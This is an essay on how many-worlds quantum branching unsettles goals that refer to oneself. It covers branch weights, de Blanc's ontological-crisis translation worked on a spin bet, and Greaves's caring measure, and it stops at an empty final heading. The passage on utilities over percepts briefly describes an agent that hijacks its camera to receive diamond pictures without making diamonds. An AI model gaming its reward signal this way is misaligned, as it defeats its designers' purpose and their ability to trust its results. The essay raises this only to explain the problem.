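# Many-worlds branching and goals that refer to oneself

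## World models with one outcome and with all outcomes

The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is the view that every possible result of a quantum measurement occurs, each in a different part of one physical reality. The physicist Hugh Everett proposed it in 1957, so it is also called the Everett interpretation. The more familiar view is that a measurement has one result, which occurs by chance. No experiment can currently distinguish the two views, but people usually assume the familiar one when they set goals. Someone who wants to win a bet, for example, wants one thing to happen to one person. If the bet depends on a quantum measurement and every result occurs, one later version of that person wins and another loses, so it is not obvious what would count as getting what the person wanted.

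A world model, or ontology, is the set of states and laws that an agent uses to describe the world and that give its goals their meaning. In a single-outcome model, each measurement has exactly one result, produced by chance. In a many-worlds model, the physical state always evolves deterministically and every possible result occurs.

### One measurement, described twice

Electrons have a property called spin, which is loosely like rotation about an axis. A device that measures spin along the vertical axis always gives one of two results, up or down. Before the measurement the electron can be in a state that combines them:

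√(1/3) |up⟩ + √(2/3) |down⟩

The brackets only label states. Physicists call such a combination a superposition, and the number in front of each term is its amplitude. Amplitudes can be negative or complex, so they cannot be probabilities. The weight of a term is the squared absolute value of its amplitude, here 1/3 for up and 2/3 for down, and the weights sum to one. According to the Born rule, the probability of a result equals its weight. An experimenter who prepares many electrons in this state and measures them should find up about a third of the time.

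Interference makes it hard to read the superposition as ignorance about whether the electron is really up or really down. In *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, the philosopher of physics Wallace (2026) explains interference with atoms fired at a barrier with two slits. If each atom simply went through one slit or the other, its probability of reaching a given spot would be the sum of the probabilities for the two routes. Instead, the amplitudes for the two routes are added, and the probability is the square of their sum. If the amplitude for reaching the spot is 0.1 by each route, the probability is 0.2² = 0.04, rather than 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. If one of the amplitudes is −0.1 instead, they cancel and no atoms reach the spot.

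On the single-outcome model, measurement puts an end to the superposition. With the observer included, the states before and after look like this:

Before: (√(1/3) |up⟩ + √(2/3) |down⟩) |observer ready⟩

After: |up⟩ |observer sees up⟩ with probability 1/3, or |down⟩ |observer sees down⟩ with probability 2/3

This replacement of one state by another is called collapse. It is a separate law from the Schrödinger equation, which is deterministic and governs the state at all other times.

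The many-worlds model keeps the Schrödinger equation and drops collapse. Observers and devices consist of particles too, so the equation should cover them as well. If the spin is definitely up, the observer ends up seeing up; if it is definitely down, the observer ends up seeing down. The equation is linear, meaning that a sum of starting states evolves into the sum of the corresponding end states. The result follows without further assumptions:

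After: √(1/3) |up⟩ |observer sees up⟩ + √(2/3) |down⟩ |observer sees down⟩

Neither term describes an observer who sees a blur of up and down. Each describes an ordinary person with an ordinary, definite record.

Decoherence keeps the two terms apart. Air molecules, light and the device's own particles quickly come to differ according to the result, so each term has its own state of the surroundings. Chua and Chen (2023), in *Decoherence, Branching, and the Born Rule in a Mixed-State Everettian Multiverse*, calculate that the interference between the terms is proportional to the overlap between the two states of the surroundings, and that this overlap shrinks exponentially with time. The superposition as a whole never goes away, but after decoherence one can predict a later measurement by working out what each term would give by itself and taking the average, weighted by the terms' weights.

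A branch is a part of the quantum state that contains definite records and behaves almost independently of the rest in this way. Branches form a tree, in which each has a single past and, after further measurements, many futures. The observer before the measurement therefore has two successors, later people who each continue the earlier one, and both remember the same preparations for the experiment.

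Whether collapse occurs is a physical question that an experiment could in principle settle. According to Lev Vaidman's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002), someone would have to undo a measurement, including its effect on the detector, and observe interference between branches. Physicists have put a vibrating object of about 10¹⁶ atoms into a superposition, but Vaidman judges this to be only at the threshold of the macroscopic. Until such a test is possible, life inside one branch should feel exactly like life in a single world with collapse.

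Physicists disagree about which model is right. Wallace argues that only the many-worlds interpretation covers all of current quantum theory, because the rival theories reproduce its predictions only for non-relativistic particles without electromagnetic radiation. Vaidman also defends many worlds but concedes that it is far from the consensus. Whichever model is right, the difficulty about goals arises for any agent that starts with a single-outcome model and comes to believe one with all outcomes.

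### Why branches have weights but no number

For many purposes, we can say that the spin measurement produces two branches. Physicists more commonly speak of two groups that each contain a huge number of branches, as *The Quantum Many-Worlds Interpretation, Simply Told* (2026) explains for a similar measurement.

Laboratory measurements are a small part of all branching. In *Decoherence and Ontology*, Wallace (2011) also attributes branching to natural events, such as radiation causing a mutation in a cell, and above all to chaotic processes like the weather, which magnify microscopic differences into large ones. These processes go on constantly, whatever the result of a spin measurement, and they have no natural step size. A description at one scale may show 100 branches where a finer description of the same state shows 10,000. If the description becomes finer still, interference between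 neighbouring branches eventually stops being negligible, but there is no sharp point at which this happens. Wallace concludes that the question of how many branches there are has no answer. Even the ratio of spin-up to spin-down branches need not settle on a value as the description gets finer.

Weights don't have this problem because they add up. If someone divides the up-branch, which has a weight of 1/3, into a hundred finer branches, their weights still sum to 1/3. So in Wallace's example, we can say that the branches in which tomorrow is sunny have a combined weight of 0.7, even though it makes no sense to ask how many there are. The figure is approximate because decoherence leaves a tiny amount of interference, but the approximation is very good for anything as large as the weather or a pointer on a dial.

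Simon Saunders, another philosopher of physics, thinks that a form of branch-counting can survive. *The Everett Interpretation* (2021) adds an argument against the simple form, which counts every branch with non-zero amplitude. The slightest change in an amplitude can change the number of such branches enormously. *Branch-counting in the Everett Interpretation of quantum mechanics* (2022) instead divides the state into branches of equal size and counts those. The total is arbitrary because it depends on how finely the state is divided, but the ratio between outcomes stays the same. For the spin above, there are two down-branches for every up-branch. These ratios must agree with the Born rule because the weights determine how the state is divided, so the count gives an agent no new reason to care about weights.

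Physicists also have no exact definition of a branch yet. Riedel (2025), in *Wavefunction branches demand a definition!*, asks what computer program could take the quantum state of all the atoms in a system and return the list of branches. Nobody can write this program yet, and physicists use their judgement to choose the relevant variables in each case. Of the two recent attempts at a definition that Riedel examines, Weingarten's gives a unique set of branches but depends on a free parameter. Taylor and McCulloch's treats two components of the state as separate branches when they are fairly easy to tell apart and much harder to make interfere, but it allows several incompatible answers for the same state. This vagueness matters little for a laboratory bet because, on the standard account, "up" and "down" correspond to separate groups of branches, and the physics of the bet requires only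 the weight of each group.

### Utility functions and ontological crises

Decision theorists describe what an agent wants with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. When an option could lead to several outcomes, they multiply the utility u of each by its probability p and add up the products. The sum is the option's expected utility:

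EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …

On the standard theory, a rational agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone choosing a holiday who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Let Amsterdam have utility 0 and Cardiff 1. If this person finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. The zero point and the unit are free choices, so 1, 4 and 5 would serve just as well as 0, 3/4 and 1. This method uses chances to set the utilities, even before there is a decision to make. An agent that no longer knows what to mean by "chance" has therefore lost this way of measuring utilities as well as a way of comparing bets.

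A utility function also needs a world model to work on. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) introduced the term "ontological crisis" for cases where an agent's goal has a definite meaning in its old world model and none in its new one. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands through the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum world model, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects, it is unclear which states satisfy the goal.

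Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written widely on decision theory, gives a more everyday example of a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. The robot's world model contains coins, other household objects, people and pets as basic items, and its utility function refers to the coins. Then a prankster replaces the model with one based on modern particle physics. The utility function no longer receives the kind of input it requires, so it returns an error and the robot crashes.

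Wei Dai thinks that people are in a similar position. Humans' everyday world models treat SELF, other people and inanimate matter as basic objects that need no further analysis, so selfishness only requires treating the object labelled SELF differently from everything else. An agent whose model consisted of particles would first need to acquire a detailed description of itself.

An agent that comes to believe in branching can keep its concepts of coins, people and prizes, because every branch contains ordinary objects. After a measurement with two outcomes, its old utility function can still score each branch separately, but it has no score for a state that contains both. The label SELF also becomes ambiguous, since it referred to one object before the measurement and now has two candidates. De Blanc's general remedy for ontological crises is a function that maps states of the new model to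 states of the old one, or to probability distributions over them, so that the old utilities apply again. What this map would have to preserve under branching depends on what the goal was about.

### Three kinds of goal

Goals about the agent's own future, such as "I get the prize" or "I am still alive next year", are self-referring. Their content depends on who holds them, so two people who both want "I get the prize" want different and possibly incompatible things. On the many-worlds view, an agent has several successors after a measurement, and philosophers disagree about whether one, all or none of them is "me".

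Other goals don't refer to the person who holds them but still assume a single outcome. A villager with nothing to gain personally may want a drought to break for the neighbours' sake. Weather is chaotic, so on the many-worlds model the drought will eventually break in some branches while it continues in others. Whether it broke has an answer within each branch, but before the branching there is no single answer to whether it will break, even if every puzzle about personal identity has a solution.

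Some goals concern the whole world, regardless of who or where the agent is, such as "as little suffering as possible, anywhere". These goals refer to neither a self nor an outcome, and they seem to carry over most easily to a world model with all outcomes. But the agent still has to decide how to add up suffering across branches, including whether suffering in a branch of tiny weight matters as much as the same suffering in a branch of large weight. A goal that only requires something to exist somewhere may become very easy to satisfy if every possible result occurs.

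Ordinary language blurs these distinctions. "I want the treatment to work" could express a patient's hope of recovery, a researcher's hope for a particular result, or a wish about how much illness there is in all of reality. In a single-outcome model, the same action often serves all three, so a speaker rarely has to choose between them.

### A bet on one spin

An agent is about to measure the spin described above, with weight 1/3 on up and 2/3 on down, and must first choose between two bets, R and S. The payoffs are in units of utility, so they already reflect the agent's attitudes to money and risk.

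| Result | Weight | Bet R pays | Bet S pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/3 | 9 | 4 |
| Down | 2/3 | 0 | 4 |

If the agent values the results in proportion to their weights, R is worth 1/3 × 9 + 2/3 × 0 = 3 and S is worth 4, so the agent takes S. An agent that maximizes expected utility on the single-outcome model also takes S, since the weights are probabilities there under the Born rule. If the agent instead gives the two results equal importance because both occur, R is worth 1/2 × 9 + 1/2 × 0 = 4.5 and S is still worth 4, so the agent takes R.

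The choice switches from S to R when up receives more than 4/9 of the total importance. Up's share is below 4/9 under Born weighting, which favours S, and above 4/9 under equal weighting, which favours R. Branch counting, which gives every branch equal importance whatever its weight, can favour either option depending on how the branches are described. A description with one up-branch and one down-branch favours R, but a finer one with 100 up-branches and 300 down-branches would make R worth only 2.25 and favour S.

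The single-outcome and many-worlds models of this bet have the same amplitudes and the same payment for each result. In both, an observer who sees up after choosing R has 9. Only the many-worlds model also includes an observer who sees down and has 0. It remains open how an agent who believes that both observers exist should value R beforehand.

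## Translating a utility function by matching predictions

De Blanc's remedy for an ontological crisis was to map the states of the new world model to the states of the old one, choosing the map that brings the two models closest to reproducing each other's predictions. This method gives a sensible answer when an agent learns that a corridor is longer than it believed. But when an agent learns about branching, the method returns a number that is hard to interpret, because the new model lacks a variable that the old goal needs.

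### De Blanc's method

De Blanc uses models with a finite number of hidden states. At each time step, the agent acts, the world enters one of these states, and the agent receives an observation. For each action x, a transition matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. An output matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. Both models have the same possible actions and observations, so only the hidden states and the matrices change.

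The utility function U scores the old states. The translation map φ takes a new state and returns a probability distribution over old states. The translated utility, U∘φ, is the average of the old utilities under that distribution:

(U∘φ)(new state) = sum over old states of φ(old state | new state) × U(old state)

If φ maps a new state to an old state worth 10 or an old state worth 0, each with probability 1/2, the new state is worth 5.

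De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that they differ only in the names of their states, φ should match each state with its counterpart. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should come close to such a matching. To make this precise, de Blanc adds a second map from old states to new ones, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. With both maps, either model can simulate the other. To predict what action x does in the new model, for example, one translates the new state into old states, applies the old transition matrix for x, and translates the result back. So φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ, and φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ close to T₀ˣ. Likewise, for observations, A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

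The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares a distribution P with an approximation Q:

D(P‖Q) = P₁ ln(P₁/Q₁) + P₂ ln(P₂/Q₂) + …

It is zero if Q equals P and grows when Q gives little probability to something that P makes likely. Each column of a matrix is a probability distribution for one starting state, so the divergence between two matrices is the sum over their columns. The best pair of maps minimizes

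Σₓ D(T₁ˣ‖φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + D(A₀‖A₁φ⁻¹)

The last two terms follow de Blanc's prose, since the formula printed in the paper multiplies matrices whose dimensions do not fit together.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. A simple search, run ten times from random starting points, found a map that sends each end to the corresponding end and splits the middle cell almost equally between the two old inner cells. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, which matches the agent's original goal. The map also preserves most of the old distinctions. If the agent translates either of the old inner cells into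 the new model and back, it recovers the same cell with a probability of about 0.85.

### The method applied to a spin measurement

De Blanc does not discuss branching, so this example only illustrates how the method would handle it. The old model has three states: ready, up and down. The only action, measuring, leads from ready to up with probability p and to down with probability 1 − p. Once the state is up or down, it never changes. In each state, the detector's display shows the state's name.

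The new model has two states, ready and superposed. Measuring moves it from ready to superposed with certainty, and it stays there. In the superposed state, the display reads "up" with probability p and "down" with probability 1 − p. This assumes that the many-worlds model yields probabilities for what an observer sees, which its critics dispute.

Most of the translation is easy. φ sends ready to ready, while φ⁻¹ sends ready to ready and both up and down to superposed. No other choice would make any term of the sum smaller. The one open question is how φ should divide the superposed state between up and down. Let q be the share that goes to up. Four terms depend on q, and each is smallest at a different or repeated value:

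| What the translation should reproduce | Best value of q |
|---|---|
| The display in the superposed state | p |
| The result of measuring from ready | p |
| Up stays up | 1 |
| Down stays down | 0 |

The first two rows each contribute the divergence of (q, 1 − q) from (p, 1 − p). The third contributes −ln q and the fourth −ln(1 − q). Apart from a constant, they add up to

−(1 + 2p) ln q − (3 − 2p) ln(1 − q)

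Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 + 2p)/q = (3 − 2p)/(1 − q), and therefore

q = (1 + 2p)/4

This is the plain average of the four values in the table. It always lies halfway between the Born weight p and one half. For the spin with weight 1/3 on up, q is 5/12.

In the earlier choice between bets, R paid 9 for up and nothing for down, while S paid 4 either way. The superposed state is now worth 9 × 5/12 = 3.75 under R, so the agent still takes S. But if S paid 3.5, an agent using Born weights would take S, and one using the translated utility function would take R.

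The agent has no good reason to act on the 5/12. In the old model, "up happened" and "down happened" are different states with different futures. The new model has a single superposed state after the measurement, so nothing in it corresponds to that difference. The old up-state persists as up and the old down-state as down, but both translate into the same new state, so a single q cannot reproduce both facts. If the agent translates either old state into the new model and back, it gets the up-state with probability 5/12, so the round trip loses the information about which outcome happened.

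The fit is also poor. A perfect translation would bring the sum of divergences to 0, but the minimum is about 2.95. Setting q to the Born weight gives 3.01 and setting it to one half gives 3.00, so the criterion's answer scores only slightly better than these alternatives.

The answer also depends on whether the models include actions that do nothing, which should be irrelevant to the bet. Suppose both models include a second action, waiting, which never changes anything. De Blanc's sum runs over actions, so the requirements that up stays up and down stays down now count twice. The best q becomes (1 + p)/3, or 4/9 for the spin, and the agent is indifferent between R and S. Adding another idle action raises q to 11/24 and the value of R to 4.125, so the agent switches to R.

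Soon after the paper appeared, a commenter in an online discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence and pointed out that it is not symmetrical. Another thought the philosophical problems were so hard that it was premature to look for specific algorithms. The spin example supports the first complaint. Swapping the two arguments of each divergence makes the quantity being minimized infinite for every possible map. If one instead adds up absolute differences between probabilities, the best q is exactly p, with or without idle actions. That would recover the Born weight, but only through the choice of distance measure, and the round trip would still lose the difference between up and down.

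De Blanc presented the method as ad hoc and suitable only for a certain class of models. A quantum state is not really in that class, because amplitudes can cancel, unlike the probabilities in a transition matrix. The example avoids this difficulty by starting from a measurement after which decoherence makes interference negligible, but the translation still fails.

### Adding a marker for the agent's branch

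One could reply that the two-state model is a bad summary of the many-worlds view, because it gives the right probability for one look at the display but the wrong one for two. In the model, the display depends only on the current state, so each look at the superposed state is an independent draw, and two looks would disagree with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Quantum mechanics instead predicts that an observer who looks twice sees up both times in one branch and down both times in the other.

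The obvious repair is to add a marker for "which branch I am in". The new model has three states: ready, superposed with the marker on the up-branch, and superposed with the marker on the down-branch. Measuring takes the model from ready to the up-branch state with probability p and to the down-branch state with probability 1 − p. The model then stays in that state, and the display shows the result in the marked branch.

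This model is isomorphic to the old one, so de Blanc's φ matches the states one to one and every divergence is zero. The translation gives "Superposed, and I am in the up-branch" the same utility as "up", so R is worth 3 again and the agent takes S.

A theorem about hidden variables explains why something like the marker has to appear. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to a pair of observations but explain them with different hidden variables. In both models, the observations are independent once the hidden variable's value is known. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses, if and only if each observation alone is enough to determine hers. One of their examples is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable part of the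 gas reveals the temperature, and distant parts are independent once the temperature is known.

In the spin example, suppose the two observations are two looks at the display. The old model's variable, up or down, passes the test because it determines what both looks will show and can be learned from either one. So any model that makes the same predictions about the two looks, and explains their agreement by a hidden variable, must contain something from which we can work out whether the old variable is up or down. "Superposed" doesn't qualify because it is the same whether the display shows up or down.

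The theorem assumes, however, that both agents have a probability distribution over what the two looks will show. In the many-worlds model, the pair "up, up" and the pair "down, down" both occur. An agent that does not yet know how to assign probabilities to these outcomes cannot use the theorem to find them. The translation works only if the marker refers to something in the new ontology and moves according to the Born probabilities, and philosophers dispute both conditions.

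### What the marker refers to

The marker causes little trouble after the measurement. An observer who has seen up can correctly say "I am in the up-branch", and the observer in the other branch can correctly say "I am in the down-branch". Like "it is Tuesday here", these statements are true or false depending on where the speaker is, even though the full list of branches is the same for every speaker.

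The transition matrix also requires one thing that is in the ready state before the measurement and in exactly one of the two branches afterwards. Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *Pre-fission possibilities* (2010) that someone about to split has no such thing to wonder about. In Schwarz's example, a person will split overnight into two successors, one of whom wakes up on Mars and the other on Venus. There will be two distinct positions to be in tomorrow, but tonight there is only one person, who has both futures. If "I will wake up on Mars" and "I will wake up on Venus" were real alternatives now, somebody could in principle learn which was true. But anyone, even God, who told this person to expect Mars rather than Venus would be lying.

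Schwarz acknowledges that separate possibilities before the split would be very convenient, for example in explaining how observations can support quantum mechanics. Saunders and Wallace have defended such possibilities by arguing that two overlapping persons are already present before the split. Their view is part of a larger debate over whether one can be uncertain about one's own future in a branching world. If Schwarz is right, the marker has a value in each branch after the measurement, but there is no fact about where it will go, so its transition probabilities are not probabilities of anything.

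Another option is to add the missing thing to the ontology. Hemmo and Pitowsky's *Probability and Nonlocality in Many Minds Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* examines a 1988 proposal by David Albert and Barry Loewer that does this. Albert and Loewer keep the many-worlds quantum state and its deterministic evolution, but add non-physical minds. Each mind enters one branch by chance and follows it. On this theory, "I" can refer to one mind, and the transition matrix with the marker literally describes that mind's prospects.

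If each observer had only one mind, all of the observer's successors except one would be bodies without minds, which Albert calls mindless hulks. If two people measured the same spin, with equal weights for up and down, their brains would always agree about the result, but with probability one half their minds would be in different branches, each with a mindless hulk of the other person. An agent that cares about other people would have to worry about which of the people around it had minds. Albert and Loewer avoid this by giving every observer infinitely many minds, so that every branch receives some.

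The drawback is that physics no longer settles all the facts about minds. If a mind in the up-branch traded places with one in the down-branch, nothing physical would change. Michael Lockwood's version of the theory is meant to avoid this by having the physical state fix everything, including the proportion of minds in each branch. Hemmo and Pitowsky doubt that a mind's chances then make sense. They consider the possibility that no mind persists from one time to the next. In that case, all the minds go with the ready state before the measurement and a third go with "sees up" afterwards, but there is no fact about which went where. A marker of this sort has a distribution at each time but lacks the transitions between times that de Blanc's method needs.

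### How the marker moves

Even if the marker does refer to something, something still has to determine its probabilities, and the agent's bet depends on them. If the marker moved to each branch with probability 1/2, the one-to-one map would still transfer the utilities unchanged, but the agent would take R instead of S, as it does whenever it gives both results equal importance.

Only Born probabilities make the new model isomorphic to the old, so only they satisfy de Blanc's criterion perfectly. Treating this as an argument for the Born rule would be circular. The method takes both models as given and looks for the best map between them. An agent that adjusts the marker until the new model behaves like the old one has inserted its old beliefs about chance into the new ontology. The Schrödinger equation supplies weights for the branches but has no term for a marker. Albert and Loewer add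 the Born probabilities as a separate postulate about minds. Deutsch and Wallace instead try to derive the role of the weights from principles of rational choice, without a marker.

### Utilities over percepts

An agent would not need to translate its utility function if its goals never mentioned hidden states. De Blanc notes that a utility function can be defined on percepts alone, meaning the inputs that the agent receives. The set of possible percept sequences stays the same when the agent's theory of the world changes, so the utility function never becomes undefined. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent with unlimited computing power, has a goal of this kind. It tries to maximize the numbers that arrive on its reward channel, regardless of whether atoms, fields or branching quantum states produced them.

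De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent usually care about its effects on the world. The reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may find it easier to manipulate the signal than to produce them. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, gives the example of an agent that should make as much diamond as possible. Designers could give an agent like AIXI the goal of receiving pictures of diamonds, since pictures are inputs. The agent might then build a device that takes over its camera and shows it such pictures, without making any diamonds.

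In Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the agent first learns a model of its environment from its observations, and its utility function then refers to variables in that model. Hibbard proves for a simple example that such an agent will not tamper with its observations. The agent in that example gains utility when its action matches a variable it does not observe, so it needs to be as certain as possible of that variable's value, and tampering would not make it more certain. But the ontological crisis returns, because the designers have to describe the variable before they know what the learned model will look like, and the description may match nothing in it. Hibbard gives the example of a utility of 1 when "John Smith" is healthy, which requires the agent to find both John Smith and his health in its model. Branching adds a different way for the description to fail. If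 John Smith's treatment depends on a measurement, the description can match two people afterward, one healthy and one ill.

Branching is a problem even for a designer who is content with goals about percepts. De Blanc is right that the set of possible sequences stays the same, but in the single-outcome model exactly one of them will occur. In the many-worlds model, all 1,024 possible sequences of results from ten spin measurements occur, each in some branch. The utility function still scores each sequence, but it doesn't specify how to combine the scores, and "the percepts I will receive" is as ambiguous as "the prize I will get".

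The mathematics of percept-based agents assumes that an agent has only one history. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from rewards to a wide class of utility functions over whole histories of actions and percepts. To compare policies, the agent needs a belief distribution over these histories, but some of AIXI's hypotheses predict a history only up to a certain point, which leaves part of the probability unassigned. Wyeth and Hutter show that one can interpret the missing probability either as ignorance about what comes next or as the chance that the agent dies. The second interpretation requires the designer to also assign utilities to histories that stop. Under both interpretations, the agent has one history, even if it is short.

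*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* drops that assumption. It describes a simple agent that records its observations on a memory tape and evolves together with its environment without collapse. Several copies of the agent with different records can exist at once. The designer starts with a loss function (a utility function with the sign reversed) that scores single histories, and the framework converts it into one that scores whatever set of histories the physical world contains. The converted losses do not always equal the expected losses under collapse. For some policies they differ even over long runs, because a single step can affect all later losses. A weaker long-run result about optimal policies holds in environments where the agent can always get from any state to any other. The framework also assigns probabilities to sets of branches, but it assumes a form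 of the Born rule from the start.

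## Splitting without uncertainty and caring about several successors

A marker for "my branch" carries the old utilities across only if it refers to something before the measurement. The fission reading doesn't require this. On this reading, one agent before the measurement has several successors afterwards, and each continues the agent as people ordinarily continue their earlier selves. An agent who knows the quantum state and the laws knows everything that will happen to it, so it has nothing to be uncertain about. Wallace, who defends a different reading, calls this one "objective determinism". The agent should act for the good of its successors for the same reason that people in a world without branching look after their one future self. When a bet pays off in only one branch, the successors' interests conflict and the agent has to weigh them.

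### The identity puzzle

Philosophers usually introduce splitting with a thought experiment about brain surgery. In a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, the argument begins with surgeons moving your brain into a new body, which you would survive. You would also survive if they could save only half of it, since people have lived with half their brains destroyed. If the surgeons instead saved both halves and put them into different bodies, the only difference would be that more of you was left, and that can hardly mean that you would die.

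It is harder to say who you are afterwards. In the spin measurement, both successors remember preparing the experiment, and both have the agent's character and plans. If only one of them existed, nobody would doubt that the agent had become that person, so each has an equally good claim to be the agent. But they are different people. If the agent chose bet R, one has 9 and the other has nothing. Identity is transitive, so if the agent were identical to both successors, they would be identical to each other. The agent can therefore be identical to at most one of them, and nothing about either successor makes that one the better candidate.

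Parfit (1971) argued in *Personal identity* that the question "would it still be me?" need not have a definite answer, and that the answer need not be very important. On his view, what matters in survival is psychological continuity and connectedness with the right kind of cause, which he called relation R (unrelated to bet R). Unlike identity, this relation can hold between one person and two others. The course notes *What Matters in Survival* describe the outcome of splitting as surviving as each of the two people without being identical to either. Anyone who insists that identity itself matters has to treat splitting as no better than dying, even though each successor has everything that an ordinary survivor has.

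In 1976 the philosopher David Lewis tried to reconcile the view that continuity matters with the view that identity does, according to the notes *Survival and Identity*. Lewis held that two persons were present all along and shared their early stages, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. Each person is then identical only to itself, so the transitivity of identity causes no trouble.

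But overlap makes "I" ambiguous before the split. Suppose one of the two persons dies soon after the split and the other lives for many years. Before it, they share the thought "let me survive", and it is unclear whose survival this refers to. Lewis replied that the shared wish can only be plural, "let us survive", and that it may be satisfied if at least one of them survives. "I get the prize" would likewise become "we get the prize". Bet R achieves this goal if one winner is enough, but not if both must win. The weights of the branches make no difference in either case.

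Saunders and Wallace use overlapping persons to argue that the agent can be uncertain after all. Lu (2022), in *Personal Identity and Uncertainty in the Everett Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, objects that this cannot work if there is only one mental state before the branching, as on Lewis's original account. Defenders of uncertainty would need several distinct mental states that are exactly alike.

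### Why an informed agent has nothing to wonder about

The philosopher Hilary Greaves has given the fullest defence of the fission reading. In *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* (2003), she assumes, as Saunders and Wallace do, that personal identity over time consists of causal and structural relations between the stages of a person's life, and that the physical facts fix the mental ones. Together, these assumptions exclude any further fact about which successor is really the agent.

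On Greaves's analysis, the agent, Alice, will see a result if and only if some later person-stage sees it and is related to her in the right way. One such stage sees up and another sees down, so Alice will see up and will also see down, though never both together. She knows this, and she should expect whatever she knows she will see.

Saunders argued that nobody can anticipate two incompatible observations at once, so Alice must expect exactly one of them without knowing which. Greaves replies that people can be uncertain only about something they take to be a fact. There is no fact about what Alice's only successor will see, because she will have two. Asking which result she will see is like asking for the exact position of an electron that doesn't have one. Alice should instead ask what each successor will see, which she already knows.

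Peter J. Lewis (2006), in *Uncertainty and probability for branching selves*, also rejects attempts to base probability on uncertainty, arguing that the supposed uncertainty is either spurious or comes in the wrong place to yield predictions. Greaves, in *On the Everettian epistemic problem*, later accepted that agents may talk of uncertainty before a measurement, but still held that the many-worlds theory can do without such talk. Blackshaw and Franklin (2026), in *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, report that the theory's defenders remain divided over probability and uncertainty.

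### Care in place of probability

Decision theory seems to require uncertainty. In its standard form, the agent does not know which of several states is actual, and an act assigns a consequence to each state. If the agent knew the state, it would pick the act with the best consequence and would not need probabilities.

Greaves keeps the mathematics but interprets it differently. The states are now states of branches, all of them real, so the agent considers many actual successors instead of many possible ones. An act assigns a consequence to each branch. The weights on the utilities, formerly probabilities, now form a caring measure, which represents how much the agent cares about each successor.

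In Greaves's example, someone who hates olives must decide whether to sign a form before a spin measurement. If this person signs, the spin-up successor will be force-fed olives and the spin-down successor will get chocolate. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Parfit's view implies that the person should care about both successors, but it doesn't determine how to weigh one's olives against the other's chocolate. Suppose chocolate is worth 1, nothing 0 and olives −1. If the person's care is divided 1/3 to the up-successor and 2/3 to the down-successor, signing is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 and not signing is worth 0, so the person should sign.

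The bets R and S work the same way. If care follows weight, R is still worth 3 and S 4, so the agent takes S, as it does on the single-outcome model, but for a different reason. On the single-outcome model, the agent turns down R because it would probably get nothing. With branching, it knows that R would give one successor 9 and the other nothing, and it turns down R because the successor with nothing counts for twice as much.

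We can infer an agent's caring measure from its choices, just as we would infer its probabilities. Suppose the up-branch has weight 1/3 and the down-branch 2/3, and the agent can pay 1/3 now for its up-successor to receive 1. If it pays, the up-successor is 2/3 ahead and the down-successor is 1/3 behind. An agent that cares by weight is indifferent, because the weighted gain (1/3 × 2/3) equals the weighted loss (2/3 × 1/3). Greaves suggests that this point of indifference could even define the caring measure.

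The measure also provides a new way to set utilities. The traveller found Bangkok exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. The traveller can now compare sending every successor to Bangkok with sending some to Cardiff and the rest to Amsterdam, where those sent to Cardiff have 3/4 of the traveller's care. The traveller's answer may change, because it now expresses an attitude to inequality among successors rather than to risk, and a person may dislike one more than the other.

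### What happens to "I get the prize"

An agent that takes R can truly say both "I will get 9" and "I will get nothing", because each statement is true of one successor. The goal of getting the prize therefore cannot just be to make "I will get the prize" true, because any bet with a winning branch would do that, however small the branch's weight.

The goal has to allow for degrees. Greaves suggests in a footnote that each successor is related to Alice to a degree less than one, so she will see up only to that degree. If the degree is the weight, an agent with bet R will get the prize to degree 1/3. Fulfilment of the wish, which is all-or-nothing in the single-outcome model, becomes a weighted sum of benefits to several people, each of whom uses "I" to refer only to themselves.

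This concern ends once the branching has happened. Alice has the relation that matters to each successor, but the successors do not have it to each other, so the winner has no selfish reason to care what happened to the loser. Suppose that S paid 2.5 instead of 4. An agent that cares by weight would then take R, worth 3, and its down-successor would get nothing instead of 2.5. In the single-outcome model, a loser can say that the gamble was good but the luck was bad, but in the many-worlds model, the loser gets nothing so that someone else can have 9. To the loser, the choice resembles a parent's decision to favour one child over another, although the agent made it out of self-interest.

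### Why should care follow weight?

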